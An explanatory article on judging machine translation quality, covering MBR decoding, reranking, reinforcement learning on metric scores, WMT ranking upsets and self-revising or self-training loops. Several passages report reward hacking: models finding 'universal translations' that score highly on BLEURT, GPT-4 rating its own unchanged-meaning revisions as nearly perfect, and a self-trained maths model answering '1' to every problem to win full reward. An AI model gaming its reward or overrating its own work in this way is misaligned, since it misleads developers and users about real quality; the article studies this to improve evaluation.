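Training raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. With scores of 70, 80 and 90, the advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Unlike reranking and MBR, training adds no computation when people use the model. But if the judge gives translations with some kind of mistake too high a score, the model can learn to make that mistake regularly.

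These methods are common. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 36 participating teams used MBR and that nine mentioned using quality estimation separately.

### Gains that people confirmed

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, compared MBR with beam search, then the usual method, which looks for a highly probable translation. Their English–German model wrote 1,000 candidates for each sentence, and professional translators marked the errors in the final choices using MQM. Lower error scores are better:

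| Method | BLEU | Human error score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with sentence-level BLEU | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 29.2 | 1.57 |

MBR with BLEURT reduced the error score by 23%. A newer version of BLEURT reduced it almost as much, to 1.66. It cut major errors caused by terms that didn't fit the context from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. BLEU fell by five points, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected this improvement.

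One reason for the gain is that good translations often use words to which the model assigns low probability. The German phrase "mit Ansage" describes something people could see coming. Beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", while a human translator wrote that it occurred "predictably". The model gave the human version a far lower probability than the beam search output. MBR with BLEURT can choose such wording if the other candidates have a similar meaning.

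Fernandes and colleagues tested more than 150 combinations of candidates, metrics and selection methods on each of four datasets. People usually rated the selected translations higher than ordinary beam-search output. However, the system that scored best on trained metrics was not always the one people rated highest.

Generating more candidates brings diminishing returns, and some sentences benefit much more than others. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates for each sentence. With 128 candidates, one translation model achieved at least 95% of the possible gain on about 60% of sentences.

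For the same model, the entropy of its first translation had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the gain from MBR and 0.43 with the gain from reranking. A developer could therefore save time by generating more candidates only when the model is uncertain. But Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured all these gains with COMET, which had also selected the MBR translations. They suggest this partly explains MBR's higher correlation.

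### Better scores, worse translations

The gains depend on good candidates. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the MBR experiment with a smaller translation model, the average BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. The smaller model's candidates were worse both as translations to choose from and as stand-ins for references.

Reranking gave even clearer evidence that a higher score can mean a worse translation. Using the larger model's 1,000 candidates, Freitag and colleagues chose the one that COMET-QE scored highest. They tried two versions of the judge:

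| Method | Score from the 2021 COMET-QE | Human rating, 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Reranking with the 2020 COMET-QE | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with the 2021 COMET-QE | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Here, the two methods that raised the COMET-QE score most produced the two worst results. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. The candidates were random samples, some very poor, and COMET-QE sometimes scored the poor ones highly. MBR is safer in this respect, because an unrelated sentence usually differs from the other candidates.

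These results include human ratings, which were missing when Deutsch and colleagues searched for translations with high COMET-QE scores. They don't show that reranking always fails. Fernandes and colleagues also got poor results from unrestricted random samples, but they got much better ones when they excluded the least probable tokens at each step or took their candidates from beam search.

Selection can also reveal smaller weaknesses in a judge. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR to test COMET and found that it wasn't sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. If one candidate has "15 people" and another has "50 people", COMET may score them almost equally, so the wrong one can be chosen because its wording scores slightly higher. Training COMET on artificial examples of such errors did not fully solve the problem.

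Reinforcement learning and similar methods can expose stranger faults in metrics, because they aren't limited to what the original model would write. In 2023, Yan and colleagues trained translation models directly on the scores of various metrics and found "universal translations" for BLEURT, sentences that score highly regardless of the reference. A model that learns such a sentence can repeat it for every source and still score well.

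### A strong model gains less from selection

Newer translation models leave less room for improvement. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidates for each sentence and used many different metrics to choose among them. The comparison was greedy decoding, in which the model simply writes the most probable token at each step. The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the others:

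| Chosen with | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no metric | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 |

Each trained metric gave its own selections the best score, but it also scored the translations selected by the other trained metrics above those from greedy decoding. A developer could easily take this agreement as confirmation of a real improvement.

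Kovacs and colleagues had human raters mark errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. By these ratings, choosing translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and in some cases the translations were significantly worse, as with MetricX for Chinese–English.

In one Chinese text, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller says it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. Both MetricX and xCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. The human rater gave this translation 11 error points, compared with 1 for the greedy translation. The error is fluent and plausible, and MetricX compares each candidate only with the other candidates, so it can't detect that the source doesn't mention stock.

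Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came mostly from better fluency and style. Gemini's greedy translations were already so fluent that raters scored them above the human references in all six language pairs. Selection could therefore improve fluency only a little, and the accuracy errors it introduced were enough to cancel the benefit. The results are less certain for individual language pairs, because only one person rated each translation.

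Metric scores for the selected translations also correlated weakly with human ratings. For English–German, no single metric had a Kendall correlation above 0.14, though several reached about 0.3 for Chinese–English.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates with each of several metrics and chose the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful combination included both trained metrics and simple ones that count shared words or characters. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and was the best method in five of the six language pairs. In the example about the seller, other metrics had given the translation about stock a lower score, so the combination did not choose it. As with any panel of judges, combining metrics helps only with errors that the metrics don't share.

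### Whether a second metric gives a fair test

Developers often try to avoid inflated scores by optimising one metric and reporting another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested how well this works. They call it "metric interference" when developers evaluate a system with the metric that shaped its output or a related one.

When neither a large nor a small translation model used a metric to choose its output, COMET and chrF agreed on which model's translation was better for more than 70% of English–Chinese segments. But when MBR used COMET to choose the small model's translations, in about a third of segments COMET scored them higher than the model's greedy translations while chrF scored them lower. Even where chrF showed no change, COMET scores rose by almost 2 points on average.

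Translations chosen with BLEURT also had inflated COMET scores, though less so. The two metrics were trained on similar data and use similar neural networks, so they tend to overrate the same translations. Evaluating with a related metric therefore removes only part of the distortion.

Prompted judges are vulnerable as well. When Pombal and colleagues used the language model Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

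The distortion was milder when a metric selected training data instead of final translations. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million by different metrics. For English–Chinese, most metrics rated these models better than one trained on a random sample. But each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had selected, so the scores couldn't show which selection was best.

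WMT's 2024 contest provided a test against human ratings. One entry, Tower-v2, used MBR with COMET and came first in every language pair according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked Tower-v2 against its competitors. The figures are soft pairwise accuracies:

| Metric | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
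| COMET, used to choose the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another trained metric didn't help, because COMET was at least as accurate as its replacements. chrF has much less in common with COMET, but it was a worse guide to quality and may also score translations chosen with COMET too low. A fair test needs an accurate metric that differs from the one developers optimised, and none of these metrics met both requirements.

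MintAdjust, the correction Pombal and colleagues propose, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that no metric selected. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores with its predictions. The improvement was small in the version shown here. A version using only reference-based metrics reached 0.851 over all competitors, while one using only reference-free metrics stayed at 0.820. This suggests that references still provide useful information after optimisation, although the test involved only one optimised system.

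### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the contest's systems automatically, before people had rated the translations. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that optimised their output with reranking or MBR. For most languages, the ranking averaged scores from two prompted judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, and three trained metrics, MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL.

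Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with only seven billion parameters, ranked first by automatic scores in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. In the human ratings, it was the best machine system only for English–Korean, where its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significant, and its median rank among machine systems in those 15 pairs was fourth. Gemini was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

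Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained. Its developers used reinforcement learning with scores from xCOMET-XXL and from DeepSeek V3 with the GEMBA prompt. The automatic ranking used another version of xCOMET, and GEMBA with two other language models. The contest therefore evaluated the system with metrics closely related to those used to train it.

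The table shows some of the largest moves. It counts only machine systems that people rated:

| Language pair | System | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | 16 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 |
| English–Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 |
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 |
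| Japanese–Chinese | In2x | 2 | 10 |
| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 3 |

In2x and Wenyiil both used MBR, which fits the organisers' warning. But using a metric doesn't necessarily inflate a system's automatic rank. Algharb used both MBR and quality estimation, and it rose from fourth place to first for English–Chinese.

Some systems answered in standard Arabic, which also affected the Egyptian Arabic results because the trained metrics didn't penalise it enough. Human raters gave Command A 74.0 and CommandA-WMT, its version for the translation contest, 34.6. The automatic ranking had put CommandA-WMT ten places higher.

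English–Czech gives a clearer view of what happened to the individual judges, since the two leading systems had no such problem with the language:

| Judge | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Higher-rated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 | Gemini |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 89.4 | 91.5 | Gemini |
| Command A, prompted | 83.7 | 83.8 | Gemini, barely |
| MetricX-24, lower is better | 5.5 | 6.2 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
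| xCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |

Both prompted judges ranked Gemini first, as people did, while all three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. Its developers did not report training it on MetricX or CometKiwi, so the scores fit the finding that related metrics become inflated together. A judge of a different type seems to have been a better check here, although this is only one language pair and Command A preferred Gemini by a tiny margin.

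The optimisation may also have produced real improvements. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in 10 language pairs within the contest's category for small, openly available models. For English–Italian, the automatic ranking put it clearly ahead of Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GemTrans, but human raters scored it about the same, within a point of each.

An inflated score could also keep another system from being rated by people. The organisers could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems in most language pairs. They took the eight small, open systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring of the other systems. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as the official result.

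The organisers of WMT26 (2026) changed this procedure. They announced that they would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones. They planned to spread the human ratings over all the systems by choosing dynamically which translations to rate. They reserved the right to drop the weakest large or closed systems if there were too many entries.

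### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also fitted a formula to the rise and fall in quality that they observed in 2022. They measured how far selection or training had moved a model's answers from its original ones, using the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence. If we call this distance d, the gain in quality from choosing the best-scoring answer followed:

quality gain = d × (α − βd)

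The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the judge's errors reduce the gain as optimisation continues. For the best of n candidates, the distance depends only on n:

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing from 10 candidates gives a gain of 0.83, and choosing from 100 gives 1.00. With 1,000 candidates the gain falls to 0.95, and with 100,000 to 0.61. The judge's scores keep rising, so they don't show that the gain has started to fall.

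For reinforcement learning, the formula was slightly different:

quality gain = d × (α − β log d)

With larger judges, more optimisation was possible before quality fell. But these experiments used no human ratings, so a translation developer can't use the curves to work out how many candidates are safe to choose from.

He et al. (2024) observed a similar pattern in translation when they used a quality estimation model as the reward. The reward went up while translation quality went down, because the judge gave high scores to some incorrect translations. They then used simple rules to detect obvious failures and subtracted a penalty from the reward. With this change, training consistently improved the translations, and human comparisons confirmed this. However, such rules can't detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

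### Safeguards in recent training

Current training methods use similar penalties and often combine several scores. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to translate a sentence and then edit the translation. For English–Finnish and English–Turkish, the reward added CometKiwi to chrF++, which compares the output with a human reference. The reward was −1 for endless repetition or excessively long output, and zero for leaving a translation unchanged unless its estimated quality was already very high.

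The English–Turkish results show why it helps to report several metrics. The last row gives the share of the original gap to DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, that training closed:

| Model | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 63.0 | 44.8 |
| After training by Shen and colleagues | 68.1 | 73.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1 | 77.8 | 56.2 |
| Share of the gap closed | 100% | 71% | 28% |

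On CometKiwi alone, the small model appears to have caught up. A gap remains on xCOMET, which wasn't part of the reward, and a large gap remains on chrF++, which was. The small model improved on all three metrics, so its translations probably did get better. But we can't tell from these scores by how much, since CometKiwi may overrate the trained model and chrF++ may underrate it.

Using several judges in the reward makes it harder for a model to exploit any one of them, but it leaves fewer unused judges for a fair test. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained with two very different kinds of judge, and the automatic ranking that placed the model too high used related versions of both. A judge kept out of training is a much better check if it is also unlike the judges in the reward.

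Human ratings remain the most reliable check, but they need to cover translations from the optimised system, because a metric that matched human ratings well on ordinary translations may still fail on those that optimisation produces. Kovacs and colleagues suggest having people rate such translations and training a new metric on those ratings. They warn that this would be expensive, and that the new metric might work only for the translation model and selection method that produced its training data.

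## What happens when a model revises or trains on its own verdicts

In a closed loop, one model translates, grades its own translation, and then uses that grade to revise the translation or train itself. If the grade is wrong, the next round builds on the mistake. A separate judge has some chance of catching the translation model's mistakes.

### Ten rounds of revision

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six language models revise their own translations into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, using 100 sentences per language. In each round, the model listed the errors it found and wrote a new version, which replaced the old one only if the model gave it a better score. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors. Self-bias is the average amount by which a model overrates its own work:

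bias = average of (model's score − true score)

For most of the experiment, the reference-based metric BLEURT stood in for the true score. A graduate student also rated 50 Yoruba examples from before any revision and after the tenth round:

| Model | Student's score, before | Student's score, after | Model's own score, before | Model's own score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
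| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-4's scores for its own translations became almost perfect, while the student's ratings did not improve. Its bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points.

Some of this growth would occur even with a fair judge, because the highest-scoring version is often one the judge has overrated. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect when models picked the best of several candidates. For LLaMA2-7B, the bias was 8.75 points with one candidate and 20.9 with 32. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8 points before any revision. Selection can't explain that gap, though a strict rater could account for part of it.

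One of the Yoruba sentences is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. After two revisions, the translation read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0, but the human score was still −11.

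Scores on a trained metric for fluency and ease of understanding did rise steadily over the rounds, so revision seems to have improved the English without correcting the meaning. In another test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reworded 100 translations by a different system. BLEURT scores fell, but the models overrated the reworded versions more than the originals. A model's own phrasing can therefore raise the score it gives a translation, even when another system did the translating, although the rewording may also have introduced mistakes the model couldn't detect.

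### Feedback based on a reference

The same models' translations improved when the feedback came from outside. InstructScore, a model trained to compare a translation with a reference, gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. After two revisions with this feedback, GPT-4's translation of the sentence about the mice was nearly right, and its human score had risen from −11 to −1. BLEURT scores rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini over five rounds.

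Those BLEURT gains may be somewhat inflated, since InstructScore and BLEURT used the same references. A developer who already has a reference translation has little need for a machine translation of that sentence. But the experiment shows that the models could make better use of accurate feedback than of their own.

Larger models may be more resistant to the bias. It levelled off after the fifth round in the largest LLaMA2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

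### Revising correct answers

Revision caused similar problems in reasoning tasks, where correct answers are known. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% when revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one.

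The check helped because it kept the model from replacing correct answers with wrong ones. If a model's accuracy is a, and revision fixes a share f of its wrong answers but spoils a share s of its correct ones, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

When 95.5% of answers are correct, revision helps only if f, the share of wrong answers the model fixes, is more than 21 times s, the share of correct answers it spoils. If the model spoils 1% of its correct answers, it has to fix over 21% of its wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. A good translator faces the same problem, since most of what it could change is already right.

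Earlier studies had reported large gains from revision. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of correct answers and others to poor instructions for the first attempt. In one task, a model had to write a sentence containing a list of given words. With the original instructions, revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the first prompt stated the requirement properly, the model's first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

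Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and similarly found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone in general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, or after extensive training for it. It also worked in a few unusually suitable tasks, for example when the model could check an answer piece by piece. They argue that a fair test has to start from the best first answer the model can give.

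### Fixing errors that someone has marked

A model that can locate errors may still be unable to fix them. WMT (2025) tested this in a contest for systems that correct translations. Each development example included a quality score and marked errors. In one, an Icelandic translation of "Come on, Tenuk, you've shapeshifted into a Thraki before!" has a score of 41, with a major error marked in its opening words and a minor one in the phrase about shapeshifting.

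The systems had to improve the translation with as few changes as possible. The main measure was the change in COMET score, and a second measure divided the gain by the amount of editing:

gain-to-edit ratio = improvement in quality ÷ share of the words changed

If two systems both gain 3 points, the one that changes 10% of the words has three times the ratio of gain to words changed as the one that changes 30%. The organisers planned to compare entrants with systems that retranslated the source from scratch and with one that made no changes.

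Lavie and colleagues report that small, accurate edits remained difficult even with the quality information. A label such as "major error" marks a wording as wrong but doesn't provide the right one, and a model that rewrites more than the marked words can damage parts that were correct. The contest scored corrections with COMET, which can miss wrong names and numbers, so an edit that introduced one might barely lower the score.

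### Redrafting first and choosing afterwards

A newer system reduces the risk of spoiling a good translation by keeping every draft. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a document eight times. After the first attempt, each request included the previous draft and asked the model to improve it. An earlier draft could still be selected if a later one was worse.

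Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the drafts in pairs, judging each pair in both orders because judges sometimes favour whichever translation comes first. A draft gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat. After finding the best draft from each model, Gemini compared both finalists with the other model's drafts to choose the winner. Gemini was judging its own work throughout, so any preference for its own style could decide the final choice between its draft and GPT-5.4's.

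To choose a judge, Wu and colleagues used human ratings from WMT25. For each source text, they drew eight translations at random from up to 18 systems. The table shows Kendall correlations with the human ranking, and how often the judge's first choice was also the translation people rated highest:

| Judge | Correlation, English–Chinese | Correlation, English–Russian | Best choice, English–Chinese | Best choice, English–Russian |
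|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.224 | 0.306 | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 | 0.157 | 20.7% | 32.5% |
| MetricX-24-XXL, without a reference | 0.023 | 0.064 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The newer language models ranked translations much better than the trained metric did. They were also more consistent than their predecessors. When the two translations in a pair were shown in reverse order, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave conflicting verdicts for 10% to 14% of pairs, compared with about half for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But for Chinese, the newer Gemini was no better at picking the best translation, which was the task it was used for in the submitted system.

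None of these translations came from Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.4, so the test doesn't show how well Gemini judges its own drafts, which are probably harder to tell apart. The evidence for redrafting comes from a separate experiment with the older GPT-4o mini in six languages. Redrafting and then selecting with CometKiwi scored better than either selecting from independent translations or redrafting alone, on two reference-based metrics, COMET and MetricX-24. COMET is closely related to CometKiwi, so MetricX-24 is the more independent check. The paper contains no human ratings of the submitted translations.

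### The generation-verification gap

A loop can gain only if the model's verdicts favour its better outputs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = average quality of the outputs the model keeps − average quality of all its outputs

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct. The model approves 50 of them, and 35 of those are correct. Accuracy is 70% among the approved answers and 60% among all 100, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

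People often describe the condition as the model having to judge better than it generates, but a gain requires less than that. In this example, the model correctly approves 35 answers and correctly rejects 25, so its verdicts are right 60% of the time, no more often than its answers. If u is an answer's quality and w is the weight that the judge gives it (here 1 if approved and 0 if rejected), then:

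gap = covariance of w and u ÷ average of w

The gap is positive whenever higher weights tend to go to better answers. In the example, the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.5 gives the 10-point gap.

The formula also shows why the gains stop. If training on the approved answers works perfectly, the model will produce only answers of the kind it approves, and 70% of them will be correct. If it still judges the same way, it will approve all of them, including the 30% that are wrong. The weights will then no longer vary, so the covariance and the gap will be zero.

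Song and colleagues observed this on GSM8K. The gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a model given many attempts at each question was less likely to find the correct answer at least once. In the "Kater" example, a similar loss of variety would remove the few correct candidates.

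The gap varied greatly between tasks. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point, even though the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't use it to check an answer. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but filtering its answers raised accuracy by 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although checking a finished sudoku requires only simple rules.

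These experiments did not include translation, which probably combines both kinds of task. A model can find a missing sentence or a changed number by comparing the translation with the source, but checking the meaning of a rare word is more like answering a trivia question, because it depends largely on what the model already knows.

### A translator trained on its own scores

*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that self-judgment can improve a translator. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no instruction training, on 13,130 English and Chinese sentences without translations. The model wrote 16 translations of each sentence and scored them from 0 to 100 using a version of the GEMBA prompt. It had to give zero for the wrong language, added commentary or several translations at once. The scores were the rewards for GRPO, which subtracts the average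 score of each sentence's 16 translations and so cancels out the model's general leniency.

The table gives the average of two trained metrics, the reference-based xCOMET-XXL and the reference-free CometKiwi-XXL. Neither supplied the reward for SSR-Zero:

| Source of the training scores | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 86.8 | 84.0 |
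| The model itself, as it changes | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| A smaller version of CometKiwi | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The model itself plus COMET | 88.0 | 87.2 |

The model trained on its own scores did almost as well as the one trained on scores from CometKiwi, even though CometKiwi was trained on human ratings and the evaluation used a metric related to CometKiwi. It also did better than the model trained on scores from a frozen copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to translate may have also improved the model's judging.

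But the starting point was artificially low, because the original model often didn't do what the prompt asked. Showing it one example translation, without any training, raised its xCOMET score for Chinese–English from 79.5 to 89.4. Training the model on its own scores raised its xCOMET score to 92.6. One example was therefore enough to get about three-quarters of that gain for Chinese–English, and about half for English–Chinese. Song and colleagues saw something similar in maths, where part of the improvement after the first round came from writing answers in the required format.

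Two bilingual annotators also rated SSR-Zero and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, on 200 passages in each direction. SSR-Zero scored 85.7 against 82.9 for English–Chinese and 91.1 against 89.7 for Chinese–English. The annotators therefore confirmed a small advantage over a sensible alternative, but they did not rate the original model or the versions trained with other judges.

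Results for smaller languages were uneven. After training on 3,000 sentences per language, the CometKiwi-XXL score rose from 16 to 79 for English–Kazakh but only from 15 to 23 for English–Gujarati. No human ratings support the Kazakh figure. The Gujarati result fits the idea that self-training can bring out ability a model already has but can't teach it a language it has barely learned.

The training was also short, at about 410 updates. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce wrong judgments, especially in weaker models.

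### When the reward rises and accuracy collapses

Longer experiments in mathematics show how badly such training can end. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) treated a model's most common answer as the correct one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times and received a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the most common one.

At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. On two of three sets of problems, it matched the best accuracy of ordinary training, and at its peak it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on separate tests. On DAPO, the hardest set, the course was different:

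| Stage of training on DAPO | Reward from the model's own votes | True accuracy on separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Rising | Rising about as fast as with correct answers |
| After 400 to 600 updates | Still below its maximum | At its peak |
| Later | Jumps suddenly | Collapses |
| After 1,200 updates | Near its maximum | The model answers "1" to every problem |

By the end, the model surrounded its answer of "1" with random text. Giving the same answer every time guarantees a unanimous vote, so the model earned the full reward without solving anything. Judged by the reward alone, the collapse would have looked like a large improvement.

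Majority voting can also do damage before this stage. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first, every other answer is less common, so training raises its accuracy to 100%. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, so its accuracy falls to zero. Average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, even though the model has lost the correct answer to the second question.

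Other experiments also found that training a model on its own majority answers can fail over time. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority voting briefly improved the model, which then learned to give "0" as its final answer even when its reasoning was correct. Training that also used rephrased versions of the questions was more stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority voting failed under prolonged training for every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. That model also collapsed, after about 200 updates, when it was rewarded for its own confidence.

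When a translator is trained like SSR-Zero, the judge compares each translation with its source, so the translator can't earn a high reward just by repeating itself. Training also rewards only the translations, so it doesn't directly teach the model to grade more generously. But the same network translates and grades, so its grading can drift as it learns. Even a stable run would reinforce a mistranslation that the model grades above a correct translation.

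Researchers can't yet reliably predict which loops will succeed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question as unsettled and notes that gains can also come from spurious rewards or from test questions that leaked into the training data. An improved test score therefore doesn't prove that the model's judgments were informative.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to train on fixed majority answers from the original model, which kept the standard from drifting and worked about as well as updating the answers. Another was to train on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify without correct answers by choosing the problems with the clearest majorities. This prevented a collapse for three passes through the data, though longer training might still cause one. They could also tell when to stop training by testing the model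 on 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, but they needed the correct answers to those problems.

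## What outside evidence is needed and how much

Unlike a maths problem, a translation has no answer key, so developers need other evidence from outside the model. The kind they need depends on how they suspect the judge's scores are wrong. The judge may score all translations too high (uniform inflation), or only those from itself and related models (favouritism). It may also share the generator's errors, or developers may have inflated its scores by optimising for them (gaming).

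### What each kind of evidence can expose

| Evidence | Uniform inflation | Favouritism | Shared errors | Gaming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people rate the optimised output | Bilingual raters for every new system |
| References written from scratch | No, the scales differ | Yes | Where the reference settles the meaning | Partly | A translator for every test text |
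| Judge trained on human ratings | Partly | Yes, if unrelated to the generator | Some | Only if nobody has optimised for it or a close relative | Little per score, but the ratings behind it age |
| Planted errors | No | No | The planted kinds | Weaknesses that optimisation could exploit | Writing the examples |
| Mechanical checks | No | No | Numbers, names and fixed terms | Crude tricks such as empty output | Almost nothing |
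| Use by readers | Yes | Yes | Those that readers notice | Yes | Slow, and mistakes reach real people |

Fresh human ratings cover the most, but developers have to keep paying for them. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who introduce the *Last Translation Benchmark*, point out that scores from different rating campaigns aren't comparable. To compare a new model with last year's, a developer therefore has to have people rate both again. Even WMT couldn't get ratings for English–Korean, so it dropped that language pair from its 2026 contest for judges.

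Mechanical checks are at the other extreme. A program can compare the numbers in the source and the translation, confirm that a placeholder such as {first_name} has survived, and look up required terms in a glossary. It needs some rules for each language, since 2.5 mg becomes 2,5 mg in German and Czech changes the endings of names. It also checks only for problems its developers thought of. A program that only looks for the number 12 would accept "12 tablets every hour" as a translation of "one tablet every 12 hours".

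A glossary can catch a mistake that every available model makes. If a Czech speaker has entered "pilníkárna" as "file factory", a program that checks translations against the glossary will flag "brush factory" even if the generator produced it and the judge accepted it. The entry works because a person supplied the correct meaning, and it covers only that word.

Planted errors are most useful when the people who write them don't also build the judge. In WMT's 2026 contest, participants called Breakers wrote difficult examples. Others, called Builders, had their judges score these examples along with the ordinary test data, and the Breakers then analysed the scores. This kept Builders from picking only tests that their own judges would pass.

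### Telling the judge what to look for

The *Last Translation Benchmark* gives the judge a written description of the mistake to look for. One of its sentences is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a form of "sestra", which means a female nurse. A model that missed the clue in "men's" while translating may miss it again while judging. The benchmark therefore includes a human-written rule that the translation must not use "sestra" or a similar word. A language model can check this rule even if it could not translate the sentence correctly.

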